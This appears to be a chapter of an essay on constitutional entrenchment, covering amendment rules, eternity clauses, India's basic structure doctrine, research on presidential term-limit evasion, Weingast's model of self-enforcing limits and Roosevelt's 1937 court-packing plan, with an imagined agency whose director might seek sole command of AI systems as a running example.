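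Strict amendment procedures do not always prevent a mistake from being corrected. The United States banned alcohol by amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban by another in 1933. Congress can send amendments for ratification to either state legislatures or specially elected state conventions. It has chosen conventions only for this repeal, partly because it expected lobbies that supported the ban to have more influence over legislators. The choice helped a popular repeal pass, but a proposer who can choose which body ratifies could also use that power to avoid one that would refuse.

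When a constitutional amendment fails, its supporters often get much of what they wanted by other means. The US Supreme Court struck down federal laws against child labour in 1918 and 1922. Congress sent the states an amendment in 1924, but too few ratified it. In 1938 Congress restricted child labour again by ordinary statute, and the court, whose membership had changed, upheld the law in 1941. In Australia, a 1946 proposal to give the federal parliament power over terms of employment failed because it won a narrow national majority but only three of the six states. Sixty years later the High Court ruled, by five votes to two, that parliament could regulate employment by companies under its existing power over corporations.

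These cases can reassure defenders of strict amendment rules. If ordinary law and the courts can adapt, a country can protect its basic rules heavily and still respond to new conditions. Canada is another example. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that introducing elections to choose senators would need the consent of seven provinces. Two years later, the government instead created an independent board to recommend appointments, a change that needed no constitutional amendment.

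Reinterpretation works less well as a substitute for amendment where the text is too definite. The US Constitution gives Senate seats to states, so after the states declined to ratify the 1978 amendment, neither an ordinary law nor a court ruling could give the District of Columbia two senators while it remained a district. Reinterpretation is also a weaker answer when the concern is limits on power, because a court that can adapt a limit can weaken it. The 1946 proposal failed because three Australian states refused their consent, and five judges later granted part of the same power without the consent of those states.

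The agency's limit could run into the same difficulty. Suppose it requires a second official to approve every instruction to the AI systems, and the systems come to handle thousands of instructions a minute. The regional assemblies might take years to agree on new wording. In the meantime, a court could reasonably rule that the second official only has to approve general policies, so that the agency could keep working. But if the director then issued a policy authorising whatever he later judged necessary, he could direct the systems alone, even though nobody had asked the council, the assemblies or the audit board to agree to change the limit.

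## Can some rules be put beyond amendment?

Supermajorities, delays and extra consents all leave a lawful way to repeal a limit if enough people agree. Some constitutions also contain *unamendable clauses*, which permanently forbid changes to certain provisions. Such a clause would bar the council of ninety from voting to let the director command the AI systems alone, even if all ninety members wanted to.

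### Germany's eternity clause

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, in force since 1949, prohibits amendments that affect the country's division into states, the states' basic role in federal lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people. The drafters had seen the Enabling Act of 1933 pass as a constitutional amendment.

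Germany's eternity clause does not list itself among the provisions it protects. A two-thirds majority might therefore try to delete the clause first and then amend whatever it had protected, as Fidesz did with the four-fifths rule in Hungary. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, argues in *Die Ewigkeitsgarantie des Art. 79 Abs. 3 Grundgesetz* (2023) that the Basic Law does not allow this. It reasons that the clause can serve as a test for amendments only if it ranks above the rest of the Basic Law, and that the clause could not bind lawmakers who were free to remove it. German lawyers thus read double entrenchment into the clause. The service also says that parliament may not extend the list of protected principles, so in 2024 the parties could not have made the Constitutional Court's size and terms of office unamendable.

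The clause protects less than its wording suggests. The Constitutional Court has held that it forbids only abandoning the listed principles, and that parliament may change their form for good reasons. In 1970 the court upheld, by five judges to three, an amendment that let the state intercept letters and telephone calls without telling the people affected, and let a body appointed by parliament replace the courts in reviewing such cases. The three dissenters thought the amendment violated the eternity clause. The court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). This may be because lawmakers stayed within the clause, expecting the court to enforce it, or because the court read it leniently, but it is unclear from the record which explanation is right.

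Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. In a 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the Constitutional Court held that no German institution has the power to amend the protected principles. It left open whether those principles would also bind the people if they lawfully adopted a new constitution.

### Makers and amenders

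It is not obvious why a ban from 1949 should outrank an amendment passed today. Both are constitutional law, and when two laws of equal rank conflict, the later one normally prevails.

In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (2017), the Israeli legal scholar Yaniv Roznai replies that they are not of equal rank. He calls the power to make a constitution *primary constituent power* and the power to amend it *secondary constituent power*. The distinction goes back to the French Revolution, when Emmanuel Sieyès separated the nation's power to create a constitution from the powers that a constitution creates, such as a legislature's. Amendment fits neither category neatly, because the people who amend a constitution get their authority from the document they are changing.

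Roznai compares the amending body to a trustee who manages property for somebody else. The people, as makers of the constitution, hand over the power to amend it on certain terms. If those terms forbid changing a rule, the amending body must obey, and a later amendment that conflicts with the ban fails because it comes from a lower authority than the ban does.

Roznai thinks some terms apply even if nobody wrote them down. He cites the American jurist Thomas Cooley, who remarked that a fruit grower does not need to forbid his servants to graft poisonous sumac onto his apple trees. Just as a trustee may not destroy the trust, amenders may not abolish the constitution. They also may not remove its basic principles, since that would replace it with a different constitution. And they must act in good faith, which rules out using an amendment to decide an individual case or to shield an ordinary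 law from the courts.

Unamendable clauses have become much more common. Roznai found them in 17 per cent of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27 per cent of those adopted between 1945 and 1988, and 53 per cent of those adopted between 1989 and 2013. *Eternity clause*, an article on whether such clauses offer real protection, finds them in 59 of the 193 written constitutions now in force, about 31 per cent.

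The weak point in Roznai's theory is its account of "the people". Sixty-five delegates chosen by state parliaments wrote the Basic Law while Allied armies occupied West Germany, and the state parliaments approved it without a referendum. It is hard to see why their work should carry more democratic authority than an amendment by a parliament that all adults could vote for. Hohnerlein, in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (2024), argues that the way people make constitutions does not give the rules in them a better democratic claim than ordinary laws, so the case for entrenching a rule has to rest on what the rule does. Roznai acknowledges that foreign powers imposed or shaped some constitutions, but his hierarchy still depends on treating the makers as the people.

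The theory also leaves a loophole for a determined ruler. Unamendable clauses bind only those who amend the constitution, so the people can still make a new one, and somebody has to decide whether they have chosen to. Venezuela's 1961 constitution did not provide for a constituent assembly. In 1999 the Supreme Court nevertheless let President Hugo Chávez ask voters to convene one, reasoning that the people's power to make a constitution comes before the constitution itself. His supporters won more than 90% of the seats. The assembly suspended or dismissed many judges and wrote a constitution that let presidents serve two consecutive terms, which the old one had not allowed.

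### Deleting the ban first

Roznai observes that most unamendable clauses, like Germany's, do not explicitly protect themselves from amendment. In the council of ninety's chain of thresholds, such a clause would mean that no number of votes could repeal the limit, but sixty might be enough to repeal the clause itself.

Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, put collective ownership of major means of production beyond amendment. By 1989 the main parties wanted to privatise state companies, so they changed the clause listing what could not be amended and removed collective ownership from it. Nobody asked the Constitutional Court to review the change.

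Some lawyers accept that a protected provision can be changed in two steps, with one amendment to delete the ban on changing it and another to change the provision itself. Others think a single amendment can do both, since the result is the same. Roznai rejects both routes as fraud on the constitution. He argues that judges should treat every unamendable clause as protecting itself, because otherwise it would mean almost nothing. But he also thinks a clause that can be deleted still has some value, because deleting it takes an extra procedure, draws public attention and may make legislators hesitate. Portugal's voters probably lost little when the parties dropped collective ownership this way, and most might have thought it absurd to stay bound by an economic programme from the 1970s. Yet a rule that allowed this would also let another majority drop free elections.

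Amenders sometimes try to make their own amendments permanent. In March 1861, hoping to prevent civil war, the United States Congress sent the states the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states where it existed. Too few states ratified it. In 2011 Bangladesh's parliament amended the constitution to put many of its provisions beyond amendment. Roznai thinks bans added by amendment cannot bind later amenders, who hold the same power as the people who wrote them. If he is right, the council of ninety could obey an unamendable limit in its founding charter but could not create one by its own vote.

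### How India's judges found a limit that nobody had written

India's constitution has no eternity clause. Article 368 lets parliament amend any provision by a prescribed procedure, which for most provisions requires two thirds of those voting in each house. Judges and politicians argued for years over whether this power extended to the fundamental rights, usually in disputes about land reform.

In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, the head of a Hindu monastery challenged Kerala's land-reform laws and the amendments that protected them. The government's side argued that parliament could amend the constitution to replace democracy with one-party rule, as long as it did not repeal the constitution outright. On 24 April 1973 the Supreme Court ruled, by seven judges to six, that parliament may amend every part of the constitution but may not alter its *basic structure*. Six of the seven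 found limits implied in the constitution as a whole. The seventh, Hans Raj Khanna, rejected that reasoning but held that "amending" a constitution means the old one survives in a changed form. The judges listed different features of the basic structure, among them democracy, secularism, federalism and the separation of powers.

The chief justice retired that week. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government replaced him with A. N. Ray, who had been in the minority, passing over the three most senior remaining judges. All three had been in the majority, and they resigned.

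In June 1975 a court in Allahabad annulled Gandhi's election to parliament for campaign malpractice. Her government declared a state of emergency and jailed opponents, and in August parliament amended the constitution to put the prime minister's election beyond the courts and declare hers valid. In November the Supreme Court struck down the central clause of that amendment under the basic structure doctrine. Four of the five judges, including Ray, applied the doctrine even though they had opposed it in the minority in 1973. The court still upheld her election, because parliament had also rewritten the electoral law retroactively.

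Parliament then tried to abolish the doctrine. The 42nd Amendment of 1976 added two clauses to Article 368. One barred courts from questioning any constitutional amendment "on any ground", and the other declared that parliament's power to amend had no limit.

The Supreme Court struck down both in *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (1980). The majority reasoned that parliament had received a limited power, and that the holder of a limited power cannot use it to make that power unlimited. They added that the limit on amendment was itself part of the basic structure, so parliament could not amend it away. The ban on judicial review would also have let ordinary laws escape scrutiny, since parliament could have authorised them through an amendment that no court could question.

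All five judges agreed that the two clauses were invalid, though one dissented on another part of the case. Gandhi had returned to power that January, and eleven days after the court gave its reasons, a member of the upper house asked whether the government would nullify the judgment. According to the Rajya Sabha's record of the exchange, *Supreme Court judgement in the Minerva Mils Case* (1980), the law minister replied that the idea deserved "favourable consideration". The house's chairman, a former chief justice, told members he had been the first judge to say that the power of amendment was restricted. The government never overturned the ruling. The Government of India's *The Constitution of India* still prints the two clauses, with a note that the court declared them invalid.

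The basic structure doctrine did not protect Indians from the emergency. In April 1976 the Supreme Court held, by four to one, that people detained without trial could not ask a court to release them. Khanna dissented, and the government later passed him over for chief justice. The emergency ended in 1977 because Gandhi called an election and lost. But the doctrine did prevent her from leaving behind a constitution that any later two-thirds majority could amend without limit.

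### Third terms and other tests

Courts elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. In 1999 Taiwan's National Assembly, which then had the power to amend the constitution, voted to extend its own members' terms by about two years. In 2000 the Constitutional Court struck down the change in *J.Y. Interpretation No. 499*, partly because members had voted by secret ballot. It also reasoned that some provisions are so essential that changing them would destroy the constitutional order.

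Colombia's constitution has no unamendable clause either, but since 2003 its Constitutional Court has held that the power to amend does not include the power to replace. In 2005 the court accepted an amendment that let President Álvaro Uribe run for a second term. Congress then passed a law calling a referendum on whether he could run for a third. In February 2010 the court blocked the referendum by seven votes to two, finding irregularities in how the campaign for it had raised money and how Congress had passed the law. It also reasoned that a president who stayed for twelve years would influence appointments to so many of the bodies meant to check him that the change would amount to replacing the constitution. Uribe was popular and would probably have won, but he accepted the decision and left office that August.

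Israel's Supreme Court faced a harder version of the problem. The Knesset makes and amends the Basic Laws by much the same procedure as ordinary legislation, which makes it difficult to tell primary from secondary constituent power. In July 2023 the governing coalition amended one of those laws to stop courts from overturning decisions by the government or its ministers for being unreasonable. On 1 January 2024 the court struck down the amendment by eight judges to seven. A much larger majority agreed that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases.

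Judges can also remove a limit that legislators are forbidden to touch. Honduras's 1982 constitution barred presidents from serving again, and another article put that ban, and itself, beyond amendment. In 2009 soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya after he tried to hold a vote on calling a constituent assembly, which his opponents said was a way to stay in office. In 2012 Congress, then headed by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber in a single night. In April 2015 the chamber held that the ban violated the rights to free expression and political participation, and declared it inapplicable. Hernández, by then president, ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

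Bolivia's Constitutional Tribunal did much the same in November 2017. In February 2016, voters had narrowly rejected an amendment that would have let President Evo Morales seek a fourth term. His party then asked the tribunal to set the limit aside, and it agreed, ruling that term limits violated politicians' human rights under the American Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets that convention, concluded that indefinite re-election is not a human right. By then Morales had run in 2019 and resigned after mass protests over the vote count.

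The basic structure doctrine and the Honduran ruling both rest on the claim that judges may set aside constitutional text in the name of something more fundamental. Indian judges used that claim to restrain a government, while Honduran judges used it to free a president from a restraint. Under Roznai's theory, the two cases differ because a ban on re-election written by the constitution's makers is one of the terms of the trust. But a court that nobody can overrule can ignore this distinction.

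### Who appoints the judges?

When a clause cannot be amended, control over it depends on who decides what it means. India's Supreme Court itself determines which features of the constitution are basic (Parliament of India, 2008). Anyone who wants to remove such a feature therefore has to persuade the judges or replace them.

A few new appointments may be enough to change how a court rules on such limits. In 1973, one different vote would have given India's parliament unlimited power to amend the constitution. In Israel, two of the eight judges who struck down the 2023 amendment had reached retirement age and could take part only because the law gives retiring judges three months to finish their cases. Without them, the amendment would have survived by seven votes to six. In El Salvador, the legislature got a new reading of the ban on consecutive terms by replacing five judges.

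Protecting the court then requires protecting the rules for appointing its members, and somebody can usually amend those too. In 2014 India's parliament voted almost unanimously for an amendment that gave the choice of senior judges to a commission including the law minister and two outside members. Until then the most senior judges had effectively chosen their own colleagues. The Supreme Court struck the amendment down in 2015, by four to one, ruling that it violated judicial independence, which was part of the basic structure. The ruling blocked one way to capture the court, but it also left judges choosing the colleagues who would decide the limits of judicial power.

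Israel's coalition turned to judicial appointments after it lost the reasonableness case. In March 2025 the Knesset changed the committee that selects judges, replacing the two members from the bar association with lawyers chosen by the coalition and the opposition. The change was to take effect after the next election.

A government can also keep the judges in place but move their cases to another court. Since 1985 Pakistan's constitution has contained two clauses almost identical to those that India's court struck down, one barring courts from questioning amendments and one declaring parliament's amending power unlimited. Most of the Supreme Court's judges nevertheless claimed in 2015 that they could review amendments. The 27th Amendment, which became law on 13 November 2025, moved constitutional cases from that court to a new Federal Constitutional Court, whose first judges the president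 appointed on the prime minister's advice. It also gave the president and the army chief lifelong immunity from prosecution. Two senior Supreme Court judges resigned in protest the same day. The new court would now hear any challenge claiming that the amendment destroyed the judiciary's independence.

Germany's eternity clause depends on how judges are appointed too. Only the Constitutional Court can declare an amendment void, so the most strongly protected principles in German law rely partly on the rule that its judges must be elected by a two-thirds majority, and a simple majority can still repeal that rule.

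Who appoints a judge does not determine how she will vote. Ray owed his promotion to Gandhi's government and ruled against it two years later. The Senate elected most of Colombia's judges while Uribe's allies controlled it, and the court still ruled against him. But in both countries the judges held secure posts in a profession that expected them to follow precedent, and the leaders were willing to obey at least part of their rulings. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen thought a rule could validly declare itself unrepealable but would still lose its validity if people stopped following it.

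### Jefferson's nineteen years

A different objection applies even to an unamendable clause that works perfectly. Thomas Jefferson made it in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, writing that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months. He proposed that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, because by then most of the people who had agreed to it would be dead.

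Jefferson expected the reply that later generations could repeal the laws they disliked. He answered that being able to repeal a law is not the same as having it expire. Legislators represent people unequally, factions capture assemblies, and bribery corrupts them, so a bad law can survive even when most people oppose it. This is also an argument against high amendment thresholds, and it applies most strongly to a clause that no majority can repeal.

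Madison replied in February 1790 that a government which lapsed every nineteen years would lose the respect that comes with age, and that factions would fight over what should replace it. Property rights, which depend on law, would become uncertain as each expiry date approached. He argued that the dead leave benefits, such as roads and victories in war, as well as burdens, and that the living who enjoy the benefits can fairly inherit the debts. Finally, he argued that people who leave a law in place can be taken to accept it. Without such tacit consent, he thought, even majority rule would have no authority over anyone who had not personally agreed to it.

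Madison's first three points support continuity, and they count against Jefferson's expiry dates more than they support eternity clauses. His argument from tacit consent may even count against such clauses, because silence is evidence of consent only if people could have changed the law by speaking up. Germans who leave their tax code alone arguably accept it, but they have no ordinary way to reject Article 79(3).

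The American political theorist Stephen Holmes offered a reply in 1988 that does apply to unamendable rules. He argued that constitutional rules can help later generations make choices as well as take choices away from them. A chess player who could change the rules at every move would not have more freedom to play chess, and voters who had to agree on a voting procedure before each election would find it harder to decide anything. Holmes also pointed out that Jefferson's principle that no generation may bind the next requires something to stop the present generation from doing so, and a constitution can. For example, a rule that prevents today's majority from abolishing elections protects the majority that would have won the next one.

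Holmes's reply justifies some unamendable clauses better than others. It supports a ban on abolishing elections or free speech, because people need both to change everything else. It doesn't support Portugal's clause on collective ownership, which took an economic question away from voters, and it counts against the Corwin Amendment, which would have helped keep millions of people from ever having a vote. Roznai answers differently in *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, arguing that unamendable clauses reserve certain decisions for the people instead of taking them away. That helps only if the people have a practical way to make those decisions, and a constituent assembly may be too hard to convene or, as in Venezuela, easy for a president to control.

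Courts can also enforce such principles so strictly that they block changes almost everyone wants. After the Czech government fell in 2009, the main parties agreed to hold an early election and passed a one-off constitutional act to shorten parliament's term. The Constitutional Court annulled the act because the constitution already had a general procedure for early elections and did not allow an exception for a single case. As a result, Czechs voted about seven months later than planned. The court had reason to be strict, since a parliament that can shorten its term by a special act could lengthen it the same way.

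Under Holmes's test, the council of ninety could defend an unamendable rule that no official may command the AI systems alone, because a director with sole command could stop every later council from reversing the decision. A permanent requirement for a second signature on each instruction would be harder to defend, because faster systems could make it unworkable. German judges deal with this problem by protecting the principle while letting parliament change its form. This gives the judges some room to repair or weaken a rule, which they would not have if the rule were built into hardware that nobody could alter.

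## Why do some limits hold when those they bind could remove them?

Most limits have no absolute protection in law or in hardware, but some last anyway. The United States Congress could change the number of Supreme Court justices by ordinary statute, but it has left it at nine since 1869. Researchers have tried to explain why such limits last by comparing amendment rules across many countries and by working out what rulers would lose if they broke a limit.

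### How long constitutions last

For *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on more than 900 constitutions from 1789 to 2005 and estimated how features of each constitution and its country changed the odds of its being replaced in a given year. They found that constitutions tended to last longer if many groups had taken part in making them, and if they were detailed and fairly easy to amend. In an interview with Leviton in *Made to Be Broken*, Albert gives their average lifespans for constitutions as about nineteen years worldwide, which is also the term Jefferson proposed, and 43 years in democracies.

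Easy amendment probably helps a constitution last, because people who can adjust it have less reason to throw it out. But Elkins and his colleagues found that past a certain point, more flexibility went with a greater risk of replacement. The political scientist George Tsebelis doubts this part of the result in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021). He objects that they judged flexibility by how often people amended a constitution instead of by its amendment rules, and that they mixed democracies with dictatorships that ignore their constitutions. Among the democracies he studied, six constitutions more than a century old are easy to amend, including Norway's and Britain's, and three are hard to amend (those of the United States, Canada and Austria).

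A constitution can also outlive the limits in it. Russia's 1993 constitution is still in force, but it was amended in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin no longer had to leave office in 2024. To learn whether limits hold, we therefore have to follow a particular limit rather than the whole constitution. Presidential term limits are the easiest to follow because anyone can see when a president has served the time allowed.

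### Sixty attempts to outstay a term limit

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked for every attempt to evade a presidential term limit since 2000. They found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term was due to end. For each country they read news reports and scholarship and wrote a memo answering the same questions, such as which method the president used and, if it failed, why. They did not count jokes or idle suggestions, and when judging informal plans they considered whether the president had taken any concrete step and whether the plan had caused unrest.

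They found sixty attempts, of which forty succeeded.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Versteeg and colleagues estimate that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. The 60 who tried are only a quarter of the 234 presidents counted, presumably because some of the 234 left office early. None of the 60 simply ignored the constitution, although an earlier study had found nine such cases before 2000.

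Courts did little to stop these presidents from staying in office. The only national court that succeeded was Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked Álvaro Uribe's third term, while Niger's court tried and failed. In 30 per cent of the cases where the president stayed, courts helped.

Public resistance mattered much more. Of the fifteen presidents whose amendments failed, twelve had met unexpected opposition. In 2017 Paraguay's President Horacio Cartes wanted to lift his country's one-term limit, and his party had majorities in both chambers of Congress. Two former presidents from opposition parties also wanted to run again, so he had support beyond his own party. His allies changed the Senate's procedural rules, and the Senate then passed the amendment. Protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, and one of them died in clashes with police. Journalists' associations and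 the Catholic Church joined the campaign against the amendment. Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run, and Congress voted the amendment down.

Versteeg and colleagues advise that opponents of a president who wants to overstay should build broad coalitions and not rely on courts. That seems sensible, but we can't determine from their numbers how much coalitions, courts or strict amendment rules help.

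### The attempts that nobody made

Data on attempts to stay past term limits leave out presidents who were deterred from trying, even though those are the cases where the limits worked best. Jerry Rawlings, who left office in Ghana in 2001, is one such president. He later admitted that he had wanted to stay but said he never pursued it because he knew it would fail.

This kind of selection can completely hide the effect of an amendment rule. Suppose 200 presidents want to stay in office past their term limits, half of them under a lenient amendment rule and half under a strict one. Under the lenient rule, 80 try because they think they can win, and 60 succeed. Under the strict rule, only 20 try, and 15 succeed. The success rate is 75 per cent in both cases, so someone who studied only the attempts would conclude that the strict rule made no difference, even though it kept 45 more presidents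 from overstaying.

In the data, all sixteen presidents who tried to abolish term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen who asked for an extra term failed. Versteeg and colleagues point out that the presidents who sought abolition were probably the ones who already had the power to get it, so the difference doesn't show that legislators find it easier to grant unlimited terms than a single extra one. They also cite political scientist Javier Corrales's study of 36 attempts in Latin America, which found that a president's approval rating was the best predictor of success.

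Countries choose their own constitutions, so selection affects the rules as well as the attempts. Tunisians made their presidential term limit unamendable in 2014 with Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's 23-year rule in mind. If the countries most at risk adopt the strictest clauses, those clauses will look useless in a comparison even if they help. The bias can also run the other way. Parties that already restrain each other may find it easy to agree on strict rules, and the rules then get credit for the parties' behaviour.

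Even the evidence for public resistance depends on presidents making mistakes. People under an authoritarian ruler often claim to support him when they don't, so he may not find out how unpopular he is until he proposes another term. If every president could foresee resistance accurately, those who faced too much of it would give up beforehand, as Rawlings did. The data would then include only successful attempts, and we might conclude that resistance never works.

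### Habits or rules?

Other studies test whether strict amendment rules reduce the number of amendments. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton conclude that a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitudes to amending the constitution, predicts amendments better than its formal rules do. In the 790 past and present constitutions they compared, no feature of the amendment rules had a statistically reliable effect on how often amendments passed. Some features even seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. Higher voting thresholds, for example, went with more amendments.

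But they measured attitudes only indirectly, using the amendment rate of the country's previous constitution as a stand-in. For the United States, that was the Articles of Confederation, which lasted less than a decade and which nobody managed to amend. On this measure, as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out, the American culture of amendment is "fossilized". But the Articles required every state to consent to an amendment, which seems to explain the lack of amendments better than culture does.

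Tsebelis makes a related statistical objection. If a researcher uses a country's past amendment rate to predict its current one, the past rate absorbs much of the effect of anything that stayed the same. Countries often keep their amendment rules when they replace a constitution, so those rules may cause what looks like an inherited habit.

Tsebelis built an index of how hard it is to amend the constitutions of 94 democracies. It is based on *veto players*, the people or bodies that must agree to a change. Amendment gets harder as more of them must agree and as each needs a larger majority. His index combines both factors, where many earlier ones counted only one, and it also accounts for delays and alternative procedures. He also asked experts how significant each amendment was, so that a technical correction would not count as much as a new system of government.

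Tsebelis then tested whether countries with strict amendment rules vary less in how often they amend, as well as having fewer amendments. Strict rules prevent amendments, so countries with them should all have few important ones. Lenient rules only permit amendments, so countries with them should vary widely, depending on whether anyone wants a change. An ordinary regression, which fits a single line through all the countries, treats that variation as noise. When Tsebelis included it in his model, strict rules went with both fewer amendments and less variation, and the evidence was stronger for significant amendments than for all amendments.

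Tsebelis is more convincing here, at least for democracies. But his index measures amendments of every kind, and a rule that usually makes them rare may still fail to stop a party that can meet the threshold alone. Mussel argues in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate* that this partly explains why some constitutions with a high threshold are amended regularly. The number of veto players depends on the party system as well as the rule. Hungary's two-thirds requirement would normally have given several parties a veto, but after 2010 Fidesz needed no other party's votes.

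In *Introduction*, which opens a book extending his index to 103 democracies, Tsebelis (2025) again argues that rules matter more than culture. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines how compliance with term limits relates to whether a legislature's chambers vote on amendments jointly or separately. South Africa's experience suggests why this might matter. Its government packed the Senate and then won a two-thirds vote at a joint sitting. Separate votes would also have required two thirds of the lower house, which the government did not have.

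Tsebelis leaves dictatorships out of his index because their governments may not obey the constitution at all. This is reasonable for studying amendment rules, but anyone who relies on a limit also needs to know why a government would obey it.

### A ruler who wrongs one group at a time

A *self-enforcing limit* holds because the holders of power would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explained how citizens can make a ruler worse off for breaking a limit. His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, such as northerners and southerners. The ruler can survive opposition from one group but not from both. He can therefore wrong one group, for example by seizing its property, as long as the other does not join in resisting him.

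A simple example, with numbers that are not Weingast's, shows the difficulty. Each group has 8 units a year if the ruler leaves it alone, and he takes 3 from a group he wrongs. A group loses 1 unit by resisting. If both groups resist, the ruler falls and the victim keeps its property. If only one resists, the victim still loses the 3 units. The table shows what each group ends up with when the ruler wrongs the North.

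| | South resists | South stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **North resists** | North 7, South 7 | North 4, South 8 |
| **North submits** | North 5, South 7 | North 5, South 8 |

The South is better off by 1 if it stays out, whatever the North does. The North expects this and submits, because it gets 5 by submitting and would get 4 by resisting alone. The ruler gets away with it, although the two groups together could have stopped him.

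The South has a reason to help if it might be the next victim. Suppose the groups always defend each other, so the ruler never dares to wrong either and each gets 8 units a year. If either group ever stays out, they stop trusting each other, and from then on the ruler wrongs one group each year, chosen at random. Each group then gets an average of 6.5 units a year. If the South values next year's income at a fraction β of this year's, resisting is worth 7 + 8β/(1 − β) and staying out is worth 8 + 6.5β/(1 − β). Resisting is better when β is greater than 0.4.

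The South resists if 3*q*β is greater than 1 − β, where *q* is the chance it gives itself of being a victim in any later year. With β at 0.9, a chance of about 4 per cent is enough. But if the ruler can convince the South that he will only ever rob the North, the South has no reason to resist, however patient it is. He can do even better by sharing the proceeds with the South. Weingast notes that this arrangement can also be stable, so a ruler may exploit one group indefinitely with the other's support.

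Suppose now that the South would help if it agreed that the ruler had gone too far, but the North has to guess whether it will agree. The North gets 5 units by submitting. If it thinks the chance that the South will help is *p*, resisting gives it 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 5 only when *p* is above one third. Doubt about what counts as a wrong can therefore keep the groups from resisting even when both would like to stop the ruler. A constitution helps by setting a limit in advance that each group knows the other can see.

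Weingast's main example is England in the 1680s. Charles II acted against one party, the Whigs, and the rival Tories went along with him. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 the two parties joined to replace him. The next year, Parliament listed in the Bill of Rights what a king may not do, so both parties would know when to resist together.

This may be why presidents are more careful about breaking term limits than about breaking vaguer rules. Versteeg and colleagues note that China's government routinely violates the constitution's free speech clause without amending it, but had the presidential term limit amended before Xi Jinping exceeded it. People can argue about what free speech requires, but not about whether ten years have passed. In the imagined agency, a breach would be easier to see if the rule required two recorded signatures on every instruction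 than if it forbade the director to command the AI systems "alone".

A lawful amendment is a problem for this theory because once a limit is gone, there is no violation left to resist. People then have to treat the attempt to amend as the signal to resist. Paraguayans did, but Salvadorans had only a few hours in July 2025 between the proposal to remove term limits and its ratification. Resistance also has to harm the ruler's interests, which it does mainly because he depends on soldiers, clerks and tax collectors who can refuse to work for him. He depends on them less if AI systems can replace them.

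### People with a stake in the institution

In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the American legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks why people powerful enough to need restraining would let a written constitution restrain them. Coordination is part of his answer. He adds that institutions gain supporters over time because people learn their procedures, build careers and organisations around them, and make plans that would lose their value if the institutions disappeared. A campaign group that has spent twenty years winning court rulings, for example, has a reason to defend the court even after losing a case.

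These supporters only have to expect that they would lose more by replacing the institution than by keeping it, even if they think it is unfair or would design it differently today. This kind of protection takes longer to develop than Weingast's, which can work as soon as both groups understand a rule. It also preserves bad institutions as readily as good ones. And it may not stop capture, since a ruler who fills a court with allies leaves the building, the procedures and most of the lawyers' jobs in place.

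Whether a limit holds also depends on what the ruler gives up by obeying it. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to accept a term limit that makes them leave temporarily than one that bars them for life, because they can hope to return. While they are out of office, other politicians have a chance to grow stronger. Putin left the presidency in 2008 under such a limit, though he kept control through his successor and returned to the presidency in 2012.

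Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found something similar in upper houses of parliament that could veto laws. Denmark and Sweden abolished theirs, while Australia and Germany kept them. Upper houses with a more restrictive veto were more likely to lose it, unless their party make-up consistently matched the lower house's. So some limits may last because they rarely constrain anyone.

### Nine seats since 1869

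The size of the United States Supreme Court is a good test because it has so little legal protection. The Constitution does not set a number. Congress started with six seats in 1789 and changed the total several times over the next eighty years, once to ten. It reduced the number in 1801 and 1866, at least partly to deny a president appointments, and settled on nine in 1869.

Franklin Roosevelt won the election of November 1936 with about 61 per cent of the vote, and his Democrats held about three quarters of the seats in each chamber of Congress. The Supreme Court had struck down several of the main laws of the New Deal, his programme against the Depression. On 5 February 1937 he proposed letting the president appoint an extra justice, up to six in all, for each one who stayed on past seventy and a half. Six of the nine justices were already that old, so the plan would have let him enlarge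 the court to fifteen at once.

Roosevelt needed only a simple majority in each house to pass his 1937 court-packing bill, or somewhat more in the Senate if opponents refused to end debate. Yet the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 10 to 8 against the bill in May, with seven of the ten votes against it coming from Democrats. In July the full Senate sent it back to committee by 70 votes to 20, and it never became law.

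Much of this fits Weingast's model. Many of the senators who opposed Roosevelt had voted for the New Deal and would have liked a friendlier court, but a later president could have used the same method against them. Burton Wheeler, a progressive Democrat, led the opposition, and the Republicans kept quiet so that the fight would not look like a party quarrel. In its report, the committee also tried to set a limit for the future by urging that the plan be "so emphatically rejected that its parallel will never again be presented". Levinson's account helps explain who else joined in. The American Bar Association campaigned against the plan, and some southern Democrats feared that new justices would threaten segregation.

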